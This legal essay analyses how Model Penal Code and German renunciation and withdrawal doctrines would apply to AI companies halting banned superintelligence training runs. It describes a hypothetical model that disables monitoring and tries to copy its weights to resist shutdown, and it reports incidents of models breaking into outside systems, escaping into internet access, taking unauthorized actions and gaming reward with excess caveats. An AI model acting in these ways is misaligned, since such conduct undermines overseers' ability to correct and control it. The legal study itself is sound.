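The Model Penal Code has another cutoff, which depends on what the defendant believed. Its renunciation defense covers attempts under paragraphs (b) and (c) of section 5.01(1), but not under paragraph (a).

Paragraph (c) covers the ordinary case, in which someone has taken a substantial step but has more to do, such as a company on day 20 of a run that needs its engineers' attention. Paragraph (b) covers someone who has done their part and is waiting for the result, such as a person who has mailed a bomb. A company that starts a fully automated run and waits could fall under paragraph (b), where it is enough that the company *believed* the run would produce the banned system, even if that was not its purpose. In both cases the crime has not yet happened, so the company can still act to stop it.

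Paragraph (a) covers people like the buyer who thinks his talcum powder is cocaine. If he were right, he would be guilty of the completed offense and could not renounce it by throwing the drugs away. Letting him renounce because he was wrong would leave him better off than a buyer who got real cocaine and had the same change of heart.

Suppose the company finishes its run on day 100 under a ban on creating a system. The final tests indicate that the model has the prohibited capability, and the managers believe the results. On day 101 they get scared and delete everything. A year later someone discovers that the test answers had been in the training data and that the model never had the capability. The company is not guilty of the completed offense, because it never created a banned system. It is probably guilty of attempt under paragraph (a), and deleting the model is no defense.

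The company's lawyers could try to move the case into paragraph (b), which covers results, by arguing that the capability is a *result* of training and not a *circumstance* like the chemical make-up of a powder. The argument is respectable, but it probably would not give the company a defense. Even under paragraph (b), the company must have abandoned its effort or prevented the crime. By day 101 the effort was over, so there was nothing left to abandon. Nor did the managers prevent the crime, which never happened because the model was not good enough.

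The Code also allows a judge to reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when an attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the defendant is a danger to the public. An example is a person who tries to kill a neighbor with a voodoo doll. The provision does not fit a company that rented a data center for 100 days, because the company may have more success on its next attempt.

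Paragraph (a) makes sense for drugs, which a laboratory can analyze conclusively, but when tests are unreliable it favors managers who dismiss an alarming result over those who believe it. A company's lawyers would want the minutes to record as much doubt as possible, though a government would presumably prefer companies to believe alarming results and act on them.

A ban on activities removes the problem but doesn't help the company. Under section 7 of ControlAI's draft, a company that works for 100 days on a system designed to be superintelligent has committed the full offense, even if the system turns out to be useless.

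### Active repentance

Legislatures that treat an offense as complete this early can add a separate rule for people who stop after that point. German lawyers call it *tätige Reue*, or active repentance. Unlike renunciation of an attempt, which is a general defense, it applies only to offenses for which the legislature has provided it.

German law defines treason as *undertaking* to overthrow the constitutional order by force, and an undertaking includes an attempt. Someone who tries has therefore committed the full offense and cannot use section 24 of the Criminal Code, the defense for withdrawing from an attempt. Section 83a still lets the court reduce his sentence or impose none if he freely gives up the plan and averts, or substantially reduces, any danger he recognizes that others will carry it on. The court can do the same if he freely prevents the treason from succeeding.

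Section 89a(7) applies much the same rule to people who prepare a serious act of violence against the state, for example by obtaining explosives or learning how to use them. This is the closest match for section 7 of ControlAI's draft, because both offenses consist of working towards something terrible that may never happen. If the British law had a similar clause, the company in the example run would still be guilty on day 70, but the court could decide not to punish it. The court could do so only if the company had stopped voluntarily and dealt with any danger it had knowingly created that others would complete the work.

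Section 314a covers nuclear explosions, radiation, floods and poisoning, and it is more generous to people whose offenses are less serious:

- **Deliberate nuclear explosions.** Someone who undertakes to cause one and endanger life can get a shorter sentence by freely giving up or averting the danger, but the court cannot waive punishment under this section.
- **Offenses in the middle.** For poisoning a public water supply, or deliberately setting off a conventional explosion that endangers people, the court can reduce the sentence or waive it. In the case of the explosion, the offender must avert the danger before it does significant damage.
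- **Preparation and negligence.** Someone who prepares a nuclear explosion and freely gives up is not punished for the preparation. Nor is someone who negligently causes an explosion, negligently endangers others, and then freely averts the danger before it does significant damage. The court has no discretion in either case.

The rule on negligence would solve the problem of the reckless laboratory. It does not ask the offender to give up a criminal purpose, only to remove the danger in time. A company that trained a dangerous model through carelessness could meet that condition, although it would be hard to say when the danger from a set of weights had passed. (German law has no separate category of recklessness. It treats someone who accepts a risk as acting intentionally and someone who trusts that all will be well as negligent.)

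Under sections 83a and 89a(7), the court may show leniency but does not have to, so executives deciding on day 70 whether to stop would not know whether stopping would keep them out of prison. Section 314a's treatment of preparation removes that uncertainty, so it would be the better model for a law meant to persuade companies to stop.

The American Model Penal Code already treats some offenders more leniently if they reverse course after the offense is complete. A witness who lies under oath is not guilty of perjury if he retracts the lie during the same proceeding, before exposure becomes obvious and before the lie has substantially affected the case. A kidnapper who voluntarily releases the victim alive and in a safe place before trial is guilty of a less serious grade of felony.

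ControlAI's draft has a similar provision, but it rewards people for reporting rather than for stopping. Section 23 would require the government to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents and unintended results if they took prescribed precautions. The scheme would also have to reduce the liability of anyone who, before coming under investigation, materially helps the authorities with somebody else's offense. In the example run, an executive who informed on the partner would be entitled to some reduction, but one who persuaded both companies to halt would depend on the judge's leniency.

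An active repentance clause could fill this gap, but it would have to name every offense a single run might involve. If it covered section 7 but left out section 14, a company that stopped on day 70 could escape punishment for trying to build superintelligence but still face the same maximum penalties for letting AI agents plan the work.

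## Whether the decision to stop was voluntary

A company that stops before the offense is complete has a defense only if it stopped voluntarily. Under the Model Penal Code, voluntariness depends on what prompted the decision, while in Germany it depends on whether the person was still free to carry on.

### What the Model Penal Code rules out

Under section 5.01(4), which Open Casebook's *Inchoate Offenses* reproduces, the defense fails if new difficulties or a new risk of getting caught motivated the decision to stop "in whole or in part". Read literally, "in part" means that an executive who stops mainly out of conscience, but also because a regulator has just called, loses the defense.

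The test disqualifies only those reasons, so a defendant does not have to show remorse. A burglar who goes home because he is bored has renounced voluntarily, provided he does not plan to come back.

The Code's 1960 commentary takes a similar view. It describes voluntary abandonment as repentance or a change of heart, but adds that timidity or a lack of resolution may be enough. Stopping for fear of the penalty also counts as voluntary, unless the fear comes from a particular threat of getting caught.

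### Kimball, McNeal and Le Barron

The Michigan Court of Appeals relied heavily on that commentary in *People v. Kimball* (1981). Kimball had been drinking heavily when he walked into a store and demanded money from the clerk. By her account, while she was sorting out the twenty-dollar bills, he told her that he wouldn't do it to her this time because she was good-looking. A friend came in and steered him out. The clerk called after him that she would not phone the police if he swore never to return, and he allegedly replied, "You could only get me on attempted anyway."

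The trial judge convicted Kimball of attempted unarmed robbery, holding that a mere lack of perseverance was no defense. The Court of Appeals reversed by two votes to one. It recognized voluntary abandonment as a defense in Michigan, but not for someone who stops because of "unanticipated difficulties, unexpected resistance" or a greater risk of arrest. It did not decide whether Kimball had stopped voluntarily, and ordered a new trial at which he could argue that he had.

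Judge Kallman dissented. He thought the attempt was already complete, and he listed several possible reasons for Kimball's retreat, including the clerk's looks, the friend's arrival and the other people in the store. The reasons for a decision made at a company's board meeting will be even more open to dispute than those of a drunk man who spent two minutes at a cash register.

In *People v. McNeal* (1986), the Michigan Court of Appeals interpreted "unexpected resistance" broadly. A man abducted a 16-year-old girl at knifepoint on her way to school, held her in a house for about three hours and began to assault her sexually. She kept him talking, told him she had two tests that day and promised to tell nobody if he let her go. He walked her to the bus stop, waited with her, apologized and said he would never do it again.

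The jury convicted him of kidnapping and of an attempted sexual offense. The court upheld both convictions, although it considered abandonment a close question. It held that a victim's pleas may count as unanticipated difficulties or unexpected resistance, so the jury could conclude that he stopped because she used her wits, and not voluntarily.

Mississippi's Supreme Court reached a different result in a similar case. According to PastPaperHero's *Ross v. State, 601 So. 2d 872 (Miss. 1992)*, the court reversed the attempted rape conviction of a man who left after the woman pleaded with him, even though she had not physically resisted and no one had come to help her.

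The third case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Le Barron v. State* (1966), is older and arose under a different kind of statute. A man forced a woman into a coal shack, threatened to kill her and started to rape her. When she told him she was pregnant, he took her to the door, where the light was better, saw that she was wearing maternity clothes and let her go.

Wisconsin's statute defined an attempt as conduct showing that the person would have committed the crime except for someone's intervention "or some other extraneous factor". Le Barron argued that the pregnancy was part of the situation, not extraneous to it. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction, relying on an earlier case in which a man had tried to shoot his wife with a pistol he did not know was unloaded.

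The comparison is weak because the empty pistol made the murder impossible, whereas the pregnancy only gave Le Barron a reason to stop. The court also was not applying a renunciation defense. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 939.32, Attempt* (2002) explains that Wisconsin does not allow that defense once an attempt is complete. Still, a prosecutor could cite the case to argue that an unwelcome discovery is an outside factor even if the defendant could have ignored it.

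### Master of the decision

German courts start from how the situation looked to the person who stopped. In May 2025 the BGH (2025), Germany's highest court for criminal cases, restated the test. A person withdraws voluntarily if he remains "master of his decisions" and believes he can still complete the crime, even if someone else prompted him to reconsider. His withdrawal is involuntary only if an outside obstacle compels him to stop or psychological pressure leaves him unable to continue.

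A BGH decision from November 2025 shows how generous the German test of voluntariness can be. A man had stabbed another resident of a shelter for asylum seekers several times when a housemate stepped between them. He still had the knife and thought he could still kill his victim, but he decided that the victim was not worth any more trouble and went to his room. The BGH upheld the finding that he had voluntarily withdrawn from attempted manslaughter, though he remained guilty of wounding. Under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would have argued that he stopped because two housemates had just arrived, which would make his renunciation involuntary if their arrival left him more likely to be caught or less able to finish the killing.

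When someone abandons a crime for several reasons, German courts look for the decisive one. In October 2025 the BGH (2025) considered a case in which robbers raided a man's apartment for the laptop that gave access to his bitcoin. The man fought back against a robber with a machete, shouted for help and bled heavily, and that robber fled. In one part of its judgment, the trial court found that the robber fled mainly because the struggle and noise had made the crime too risky, which would make his withdrawal involuntary. In another part, it found that he fled solely because the blood had shocked him, which could make it voluntary. The BGH sent the case back because only one of these could be the decisive motive.

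Feldmanis (2013) contrasts a psychological view of voluntariness with a normative view, under which a court evaluates the motive itself. On the psychological view, a decision to stop out of cold calculation can be as voluntary as one made out of remorse. The BGH (1993) even allows the defense to someone who stops because he has already achieved what he wanted, such as an attacker who meant to teach his victim a lesson and thinks he has done so.

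### Eight reasons for stopping on day 70

Suppose further checks show that the day-60 test in the example run was a false alarm. The company knows it has not yet built the banned system, but it meant to build one and expected to finish by day 100. It then stops for good on day 70. The table shows how its reason for stopping would probably affect the defense.

| Reason for stopping | Voluntary under the Model Penal Code? | Voluntary in Germany? |
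| --- | --- | --- |
| Remorse | Yes | Yes |
| A frightening safety test | Probably | Yes, unless the managers were too shocked to go on |
| A stalled learning curve | No | Only if the managers think the run can still succeed |
| Cost | Yes if costs are as expected, probably not if they have jumped | Yes, unless the company cannot pay |
| An announced inspection | No | Usually not |
| A threatened leak | No, if it would help the authorities | Not if the risk has become unacceptable |
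| A rival's success | Probably | Yes |
| A staff revolt | Not if it hampers the run | Yes, if the company could still finish |

If the model's learning curve, the graph of its performance during training, flattens on day 65, the crime has become harder to commit, and under the Code a decision to stop for that reason is not voluntary. Michigan's courts also treat stopping as involuntary when someone realizes that the crime cannot succeed, according to the Michigan Courts' *Abandonment and Renunciation*, a guide for the state's judges.

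In Germany, if the managers conclude that the run cannot produce the banned system with the means at hand, the attempt counts as failed and they can no longer withdraw from it. *Übersicht Rücktritt* (Kunovic, Wache and Degen, 2025) gives the example of a burglar who cracks a safe and finds it empty. But if the managers think another month of training would probably work and decide to stop anyway, they can still withdraw voluntarily.

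Cost works in much the same way. If a company always knew that the last 30 days would cost $200 million and stops on day 70 to save the money, it has learned nothing new. If the data center's owner doubles the rent on day 68, the crime has arguably become harder to commit. A company that has run out of money is in the same position as James Young, the band director who cancelled his motel room because he could not pay for it, and would fail both tests.

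Under the Code, stopping because of an inspection defeats the defense unless the company expected the inspection from the start. If it knew on day 1 that inspectors would come on day 71 and stops out of fear on day 70, it can still claim the defense by arguing that it acted out of mere timidity. German courts would consider how serious the threat looked to the managers. If the managers stopped even though they were confident of fooling the inspectors, they were still masters of the decision.

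Whether stopping in response to a threatened leak is voluntary depends on what the leak would reveal. Suppose an employee threatens to publish messages in which the managers say they want to build the banned system. Those messages would help a prosecutor, so stopping because of the threat is involuntary under the Code. If the employee threatens only to reveal that the chief executive is rude to his staff, the company may stop to avoid embarrassment, but the threat doesn't make the crime more likely to be detected or harder to complete.

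The Code's list of reasons that make stopping involuntary also leaves out disappointment. If a rival abroad announces that it has built a superintelligent system, the company may stop because second place is worth much less, even though finishing is no harder than before. A court that required repentance would probably reject the defense. The Michigan guide quotes a definition of voluntary abandonment as the result of "repentance or a genuine change of heart". The company's executives would be better placed in Germany, since the man in the shelter also decided that finishing was not worth it.

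A staff revolt can prevent a company from continuing a training run, persuade it to stop, or both. If half the engineers walk out and nobody else can keep the run going, the company has stopped because it had to. If the engineers write an open letter but keep working, managers whom the letter persuades to stop are closer to Ross, who left when the woman pleaded with him. *McNeal* suggests that an American jury could still treat the letter as unexpected resistance. Under the German test, persuasion by others does not make a decision involuntary.

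### Stopping because the system looks uncontrollable

Stopping because of a frightening safety test result is the hardest case under the Code, and probably the most important, since such a result is the reason most people would want a laboratory to stop.

Suppose that on day 69 the company's engineers tell the model, as a test, that they are about to shut it down. The model disables their monitoring software and tries to copy its weights to another machine. The managers conclude that by day 100 they would have a superintelligent system they could not control, and they stop the run on day 70 because the prospect terrifies them.

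The company is better off accepting that the test result was new and arguing that the result made the crime less attractive without making it more difficult. It could instead argue that the danger was apparent from the start, because people had been warning about uncontrollable AI for years. But a general warning is different from a log of what the company's own model did, and the company would be telling the jury that it knew the danger when it began.

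The Code's wording supports that argument. The crime is creating a system with the prohibited capability, and the test result does not make that harder. The company still has the chips and the engineers, and it only has to leave the software running for another 30 days to commit the crime. It is like an arsonist who decides not to burn a warehouse because he notices people asleep in the house next door, even though the warehouse would burn as easily as before.

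The 1960 commentary supports the same conclusion. If stopping out of timidity or a general fear of prison can be voluntary, it would be strange to treat stopping out of fear of the AI system itself as involuntary.

A prosecutor would describe the criminal purpose more narrowly, as building a superintelligence that the company could control and sell. On day 69, he would argue, the company met what *Kimball* calls an unanticipated difficulty. It found out that building one would be much harder than it had thought, because before it could use the model for anything, it would have to solve a research problem that nobody had solved.

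He could also draw on the other two cases. The girl in *McNeal* could not have stopped her attacker by force, but the court still let the jury treat her pleas as a difficulty. *Le Barron* is closer, because the man could still have committed the crime but became unwilling after discovering a fact that the court called an extraneous factor.

I would expect the company to win this argument under the Code, though not easily.

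The ban prohibits creating the system whether or not anyone can control it, so control and profit are not part of the *criminal* purpose. If every disappointed commercial hope counted as a difficulty, hardly any company could renounce, since companies seldom cancel projects that are going well. *Le Barron* interpreted a statute with different wording, and the pleas in *McNeal* were a victim's attempt to prevent the crime. The model in the example resisted being shut down, but that is no obstacle to finishing it.

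The outcome is less certain in Michigan, where *McNeal* leaves a lot to the jury and the company would have to prove that it stopped voluntarily.

Small changes in the facts could also defeat the defense. If the model had been corrupting its own checkpoints, so that the company needed new hardware and another month to finish, the crime would have become harder to complete. The managers might also have feared getting caught, because a system that copies itself onto other people's computers is difficult to hide. A manager who stops for fear that the model will get out and kill people can renounce voluntarily, but under the Code the manager loses the defense if fear of being traced is also a motive.

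The executives would have an easier time in Germany, because they knew they could finish the run and it doesn't matter that a test prompted them to reconsider. A prosecutor might argue that they were too shaken to continue. famos' *Würzburger Blutbad* (2024), a commentary on a BGH case about a man who guided rescuers to the victim he had nearly killed, explains that a withdrawal may be involuntary if emotional shock itself compelled it. That would be hard to show for executives who sat through a presentation, asked questions and took a vote.

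The prosecutor could also argue that the attempt had already failed. According to teaching notes from Universität Bonn, some German scholars treat an attempt as failed when its object falls short of what the offender planned to get, particularly in value. An uncontrollable system might be worthless to a company that wanted a product. But the BGH treats an attempt as failed only if the offender can no longer complete the crime and realizes it, or believes he can't. The executives believed they could still complete it.

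### Whose motive counts in a company

A company's decision to stop may involve a board, a chief executive and hundreds of engineers, all with different reasons. Section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code sets out when a company is guilty of an offense, but not whose renunciation counts as the company's.

For serious offenses in the Code, the company is guilty if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the crime. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else whose duties are important enough that their conduct can fairly represent company policy. For offenses in other statutes that plainly target companies, the company is generally guilty if any employee committed the offense on its behalf and within the scope of the job. A ban on superintelligence would probably be one of those statutes. But a charge of *attempting* to violate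 it would rest on section 5.01 of the Code, so the company could argue for the narrower rule that applies to Code offenses.

The simplest approach would be to look at the motives of whoever used their power to stop the run. If that was the board, the votes may settle the question. Suppose a board of seven votes five to two to stop, and three of the five are afraid of the system while the other two are afraid of an inspection. Without those two, the motion would have failed, so the inspection is part of the reason the company stopped. If all five had been afraid of the system and a sixth director had joined them because of the inspection, the company could say that his vote changed nothing. The prosecutor would reply that his motive was still part of the decision, even though his vote wasn't needed.

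Suppose the chief executive takes the inspector's call on day 69, tells nobody, and shows the directors the alarming test result so that they will vote to stop. The directors have renounced voluntarily, but he has not. It is unclear whether the company has, because the directors acted on the test result, while the chief executive, a high managerial agent, prompted their vote because of the inspector's call. A statute could resolve this by specifying whose motives count.

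An engineer's motives would normally matter only to her own defense. But if she halts the run for reasons of conscience, and the company had authorized her to halt runs on safety grounds, it can claim her decision as its own. It could argue that if a prosecutor may attribute an engineer's crime to the company, her motive for stopping should be attributed to it as well. If she had no such authority, the decision that counts is management's later decision whether to restart the run.

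The problem is smaller in Germany because companies do not face criminal prosecution there. The BGH's October 2025 decision requires courts to assess each participant's withdrawal separately, so the chief executive's secret would not count against the directors.

### Minutes, test reports and messages

The order of events would be the first thing to establish. If the safety team reported the test result at nine in the morning, the chief executive called a board meeting at noon and the inspector phoned at four, the company has a strong case that it stopped voluntarily. If the inspector phoned at eight that morning, the company has to explain why the test result would have led it to stop without the call.

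Test reports would usually be better evidence than minutes, because engineers write them before anyone knows that the company will stop. They could also hurt the company. If they showed that the model had tried to disable its monitoring on days 40 and 55, and the managers had carried on both times, a jury would wonder why the same behavior frightened them on day 69.

Board minutes record the official reason for stopping, and lawyers often help write them. Under the Code, those lawyers would have a strong incentive to record only one reason. A careful board considers everything relevant, including the chance of an investigation, but a line such as "counsel noted increased interest from the regulator" could help a prosecutor prove that fear of detection was part of the motive. In Germany, the same line would matter only if it helped show that this fear was the decisive motive.

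If a director privately writes "thank God, the inspectors are here on Thursday" an hour after the vote, prosecutors can use the message as evidence that the board stopped because it feared being caught, and even a carefully drafted resolution won't overcome it. Emails with the company's lawyers are normally confidential, but a company that bases its defense on what its directors were thinking may have to disclose the legal advice they received.

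The company also has to use its records for more than one defense. It wants evidence that its managers doubted the day-60 result, to avoid a charge that it believed it had already built the banned system, and evidence that they believed the result on day 69, to show that fear of the system made them stop. Both can be true, especially if the engineers found a specific fault in the first test and checked the second for it, but the company will need their notes to prove it.

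## Whether the work was given up or only postponed

A company that stopped voluntarily still has no renunciation defense under the Model Penal Code if it planned to start again. Renunciation is not complete under section 5.01(4) when a person decides to postpone the crime "until a more advantageous time" or to transfer the effort to "another but similar objective or victim".

The defense depends on the person's intention when he stops. If a burglar honestly gives up in March and relapses in October, he can still use the defense against a charge over the March attempt. Prosecutors will say the relapse proves he never meant to give up. They could have argued something similar from Kimball's alleged remark to the store clerk that he wouldn't rob her "this time".

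German courts are less demanding. They require the offender to give up only the particular offense he had begun, even if he is planning a different one. In 1988 the BGH accepted that a man could voluntarily withdraw from trying to kill one person although he stopped to kill another. Under the Code, he would have lost the defense because he turned to a second victim. Even in Germany, executives who intend to resume the same run from the same checkpoint have probably not given up the offense.

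### Pauses, releases, runs and projects

A company that says it has stopped may have paused a training run, or it may have cancelled the run, a release or the whole project. Only cancelling the project clearly gives up the purpose of building a banned system.

A company that pauses a run keeps its checkpoints and its plan, so it has postponed the work. Cancelling a release keeps the model away from customers, but a law against *creating* the system still applies. Cancelling would matter more under a law that also bans deployment, as the American bill would.

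Cancelling a run ends only one route to the system. A company that cancels a run and starts designing its replacement resembles James Young, who gave up his motel room but kept looking for the girl. Even cancelling the project is not enough if the managers know that another team in the company is working toward the same system and want that team to succeed.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. No ban on superintelligence was in force, so neither company needed a defense. Their pauses are useful here only as realistic examples for testing the rule.

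In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described that run as "on hold" while the company gathered more evidence of alignment (that its models behave as intended) "before proceeding". OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

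If a company halted a banned run and announced it in those words, it would have no defense under the Code, because "before proceeding" shows that it intended to proceed. The restart ten days later would confirm this, but a prosecutor would not need that evidence.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day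 pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI's decision about its GPT-6.1 Astra model is harder to classify. OpenAI called off the planned October release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new date, which sounds more final than a pause. But OpenAI planned to use the same base model for future GPT-6 models, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

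By December, users of the coding tool Grok Build were being promised "the more capable Astra and Sol 6.2 models", according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these models was developed from the shelved version.

Suppose a law banned the release of models with a certain capability, and a company shelved one such model because the model was dishonest. If the company planned to train the dishonesty out and release a successor with the same capability, it would only have postponed the crime. If it instead planned to use the base model for a weaker product without the capability, its renunciation would be complete, even though it kept most of its work.

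Anthropic's summer pause covered only part of its training. Reinforcement learning uses *environments*, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests. By August 31 most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software. A company that permanently dropped its riskiest tasks but kept building a banned system with the rest would not have renounced that system.

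Anthropic had also discarded some training in February. One of its models, Mythos Preview, had begun to game its scoring, for example by adding excessive caveats, which earned a reward meant for honesty. The company rolled back three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. It gave up those three days of work for good, but it was still pursuing the same goal by a better route. The rollback would therefore not have been a renunciation if that goal had been a banned system.

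The clearest postponement came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

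If a company delayed a banned run like this, its best argument would be that it had not yet committed an attempt. Pre-training had not begun, so the company might only have been preparing. If it had already taken a substantial step, perhaps by assembling the training data and testing the method on smaller models, postponing the run would not be a defense.

It can also be difficult to find out what a company has decided. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. A prosecutor could at least demand the schedules and compare what a company told the court with what it told its investors. The article reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for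 its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company that swore it had cancelled a project would struggle to explain why it had described the project as delayed in its prospectus.

### A new name, a smaller run or another country

Suppose the company in the example run closes "Project Alder" on day 70 and opens "Project Birch" three weeks later, starting from the day-70 checkpoint. If the managers planned this when they stopped, they have no defense. If they honestly gave up and a new chief executive revived the work a year later, the first renunciation still stands, but the company commits a new attempt when it restarts. The jury would have to decide whether the managers had given up or planned to resume, and the outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof.

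Whether using less computation helps the defense depends on what the law bans. The imaginary law in the example bans a capability, so if the company switches to a more efficient method that should reach the same capability with half the computation, it is still trying to commit the same crime.

Under a ban on training beyond 10^25 operations, shortening a run to stay below the limit could be a complete renunciation. If the run would cross the limit at the end of day 10, the company could decide on day 9 to stop just before then. It would no longer be planning to break the law, even if it wanted to get as close to the limit as possible. But it would still be planning to break the law if it meant to continue from the last checkpoint and call the extra training a separate run. The American bill might cover even the shortened run because, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, it also penalizes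 attempts to "circumvent" the rules.

It is harder to say whether a company has given up the work if it moves the work abroad. Suppose the company sends the day-70 checkpoint to a subsidiary in a country with no ban, and the subsidiary finishes the training. A prosecutor would say that the company had moved the crime rather than abandoned it, because the system is the same. But the Code refers to transferring the *criminal* effort, and finishing the system may not be a crime in the other country. Under the Code, helping from home with an act abroad is generally an offense only if the act is criminal in both places.

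The company could therefore argue that it had given up the crime even though it continued the project, like someone who closes an illegal casino and opens another in a state where casinos are legal. The argument would fail if the ban covered domestic companies wherever they worked. It would be much weaker if engineers at headquarters still directed the training remotely, because part of the work would still take place in the home country.

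The company might instead sell the checkpoints to someone who intends to finish the run. If the price includes a share of the profits from the finished system, the company still wants the crime to happen and has only handed the last 30 days of training to someone else. If it takes cash and has no interest in what follows, it can argue that it no longer has a criminal purpose. A jury might doubt that, especially if the buyer paid extra because the model was nearly finished.

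### Stopping until it is safe, or until it is legal

Many people at AI companies would want to stop "until it is safe". Under the Code, that is probably not a complete renunciation.

The company could rely on section 2.02(6) of the Code, under which a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition "negatives the harm or evil" the law is meant to prevent. A man who enters a house planning to steal only if he finds cash still has the purpose of stealing, but someone who plans to take a coat only if it turns out to be his own does not intend theft. The company would argue that its condition also removes the harm, because the ban exists to prevent disaster and the company will not build the system unless it can avoid one.

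This argument is attractive but should fail under a ban on creating the system at all. Such a ban does not let developers decide for themselves when superintelligence is safe, and a company that plans to resume when its own tests look good is planning to do that. The argument would be stronger under a law that prohibited only unsafe systems.

A company that stops only until the *law* permits the work can still renounce completely, because doing something after it becomes legal is not a crime. It can renounce on day 70, keep its engineers and lobby for repeal. The American bill even provides for some companies to wait for a charter. A company that stopped, applied for a charter and did not resume until it received one would have given up any plan to break the bill's pause on large systems. It would still have to give up any plan to build superintelligence, which the bill bans permanently.

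Under this distinction, a company that says it will resume when it has solved the safety problem has no defense, while a company that says it will resume if Congress repeals the ban has one, even if it cares much less about safety. A cautious company's lawyers would therefore want its board to choose the second wording, but the board would have to mean it for the defense to apply.

A board may also pause the run before deciding whether to cancel it, for instance to spend two weeks checking an alarming test result. It has not renounced yet, though it still can if the offense remains incomplete. The delay is risky because an inspector might call before the board decides, which would make a later decision to cancel look involuntary.

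German law may be more lenient toward a company that stops only until it is safe to resume. If the executives scrap the run and hope to try a different design later, they have arguably given up the offense they began. They probably have not given it up if they keep the day-70 checkpoint ready so that training can continue when the safety team approves.

### A laboratory that has learned enough

In 1993, the BGH's Grand Senate for Criminal Matters, which settles disagreements among the court's criminal panels, ruled on people who stop because they already have what they wanted (BGHSt 39, 221). The attacker in that case had stabbed a man to teach him a lesson, accepting that the man might die.

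The Grand Senate rejected the argument that the attacker had nothing left to give up once he had taught his victim a lesson. Section 24 of the Criminal Code requires the offender to give up the offense, which here was killing. A man who could go on to kill but chooses not to has given up that offense, provided he does not think he has already done enough to cause death. The court also wanted attackers in this position to have a reason to spare their victims.

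An AI company might stop for a similar reason. Suppose it starts the example run to find out whether a new training method works, accepting that it may create the banned system. By day 70 it has its answer, and it stops although it could easily finish the run. On the Grand Senate's reasoning, the executives have withdrawn from the attempt, because the offense is creating the system and they have chosen not to create it.

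A company that halts a training run because it has learned enough might not need the renunciation defense under the Model Penal Code, since it may never have had the purpose of building the banned system. If it did have that purpose, whether its renunciation is complete depends on what it plans to do with the results. If it stopped because it can now design a cheaper run for next spring, it has only postponed the crime. Its renunciation is complete if it has dropped the banned system and wants to use the results to improve a lawful product.

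The German rule works better for stabbings than for training runs. A stabbing victim who survives is no easier to kill a year later. But even if a company's executives sincerely give up the project, its engineers still know what they learned from 70 days of training, so the company could probably reach the same point again more quickly and at lower cost.

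## Halting the run and dealing with the weights

A board can decide on day 70 to give up the banned system for good, but the training software will keep running until somebody stops it. The company will then have 70 checkpoints and must decide whether to keep them, delete them or hand them over.

### Unfinished and finished attempts

German courts classify attempts by what the offender believes after his last act. If he thinks he has not yet done enough to complete the crime but still could, the attempt is *unfinished*, and he only has to stop. If he thinks he may already have done enough, the attempt is *finished*, and he has to prevent the result. Both rules come from section 24(1) of the *Criminal Code*.

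The BGH (2025) applied this test to a man who had stabbed someone in the neck. The knife severed three arteries, and the victim would have died without emergency surgery. But the victim stayed on his feet and swore at his attacker, who may therefore have thought the wound was not fatal. The court accepted that any attempt to kill was unfinished and that the attacker had withdrawn from it simply by leaving. He still got four and a half years for the wounding.

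If the offender had thought the victim might die, he would have had to prevent the death, for example by calling an ambulance. An offender who is indifferent to the result, or who never thinks about it, also has a finished attempt, according to a BGH decision of November 2025 in the legal database Omnilex (2025). Someone who wrongly believes he has done enough to kill can still abandon the attempt just by stopping, but only if he realizes his mistake almost immediately (BGH, 2025).

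The German case that most resembles an automated training run involves a man who opened two gas taps in his apartment to kill himself, in a building with twelve households. He realized only afterwards that an explosion might kill his neighbors, and at first he accepted that. Then he changed his mind and called the fire brigade, and when he felt they were not taking him seriously, he called the police. He refused to turn off the gas because he still wanted to die. Firefighters evacuated about 50 people and closed the taps.

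The trial court convicted him of attempted murder, reasoning that he had not done enough. The BGH (2002) acquitted him, holding that someone who prevents the crime does not have to choose the safest way to do so, provided he wants to prevent it and thinks his method will work.

When the man opened the taps, he had not yet thought of the neighbors, so that act was not attempted murder. Any attempt lay in leaving the taps open after he thought of them. Similarly, a company might start an honest commercial run, learn on day 60 that it may be creating the banned system, accept that risk and let the run continue. German law can hold someone who creates a danger responsible for averting it. The BGH treats an attempt by failing to act like a finished attempt, so the company would have to end the run to abandon the attempt.

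### Whether a run needs people to continue

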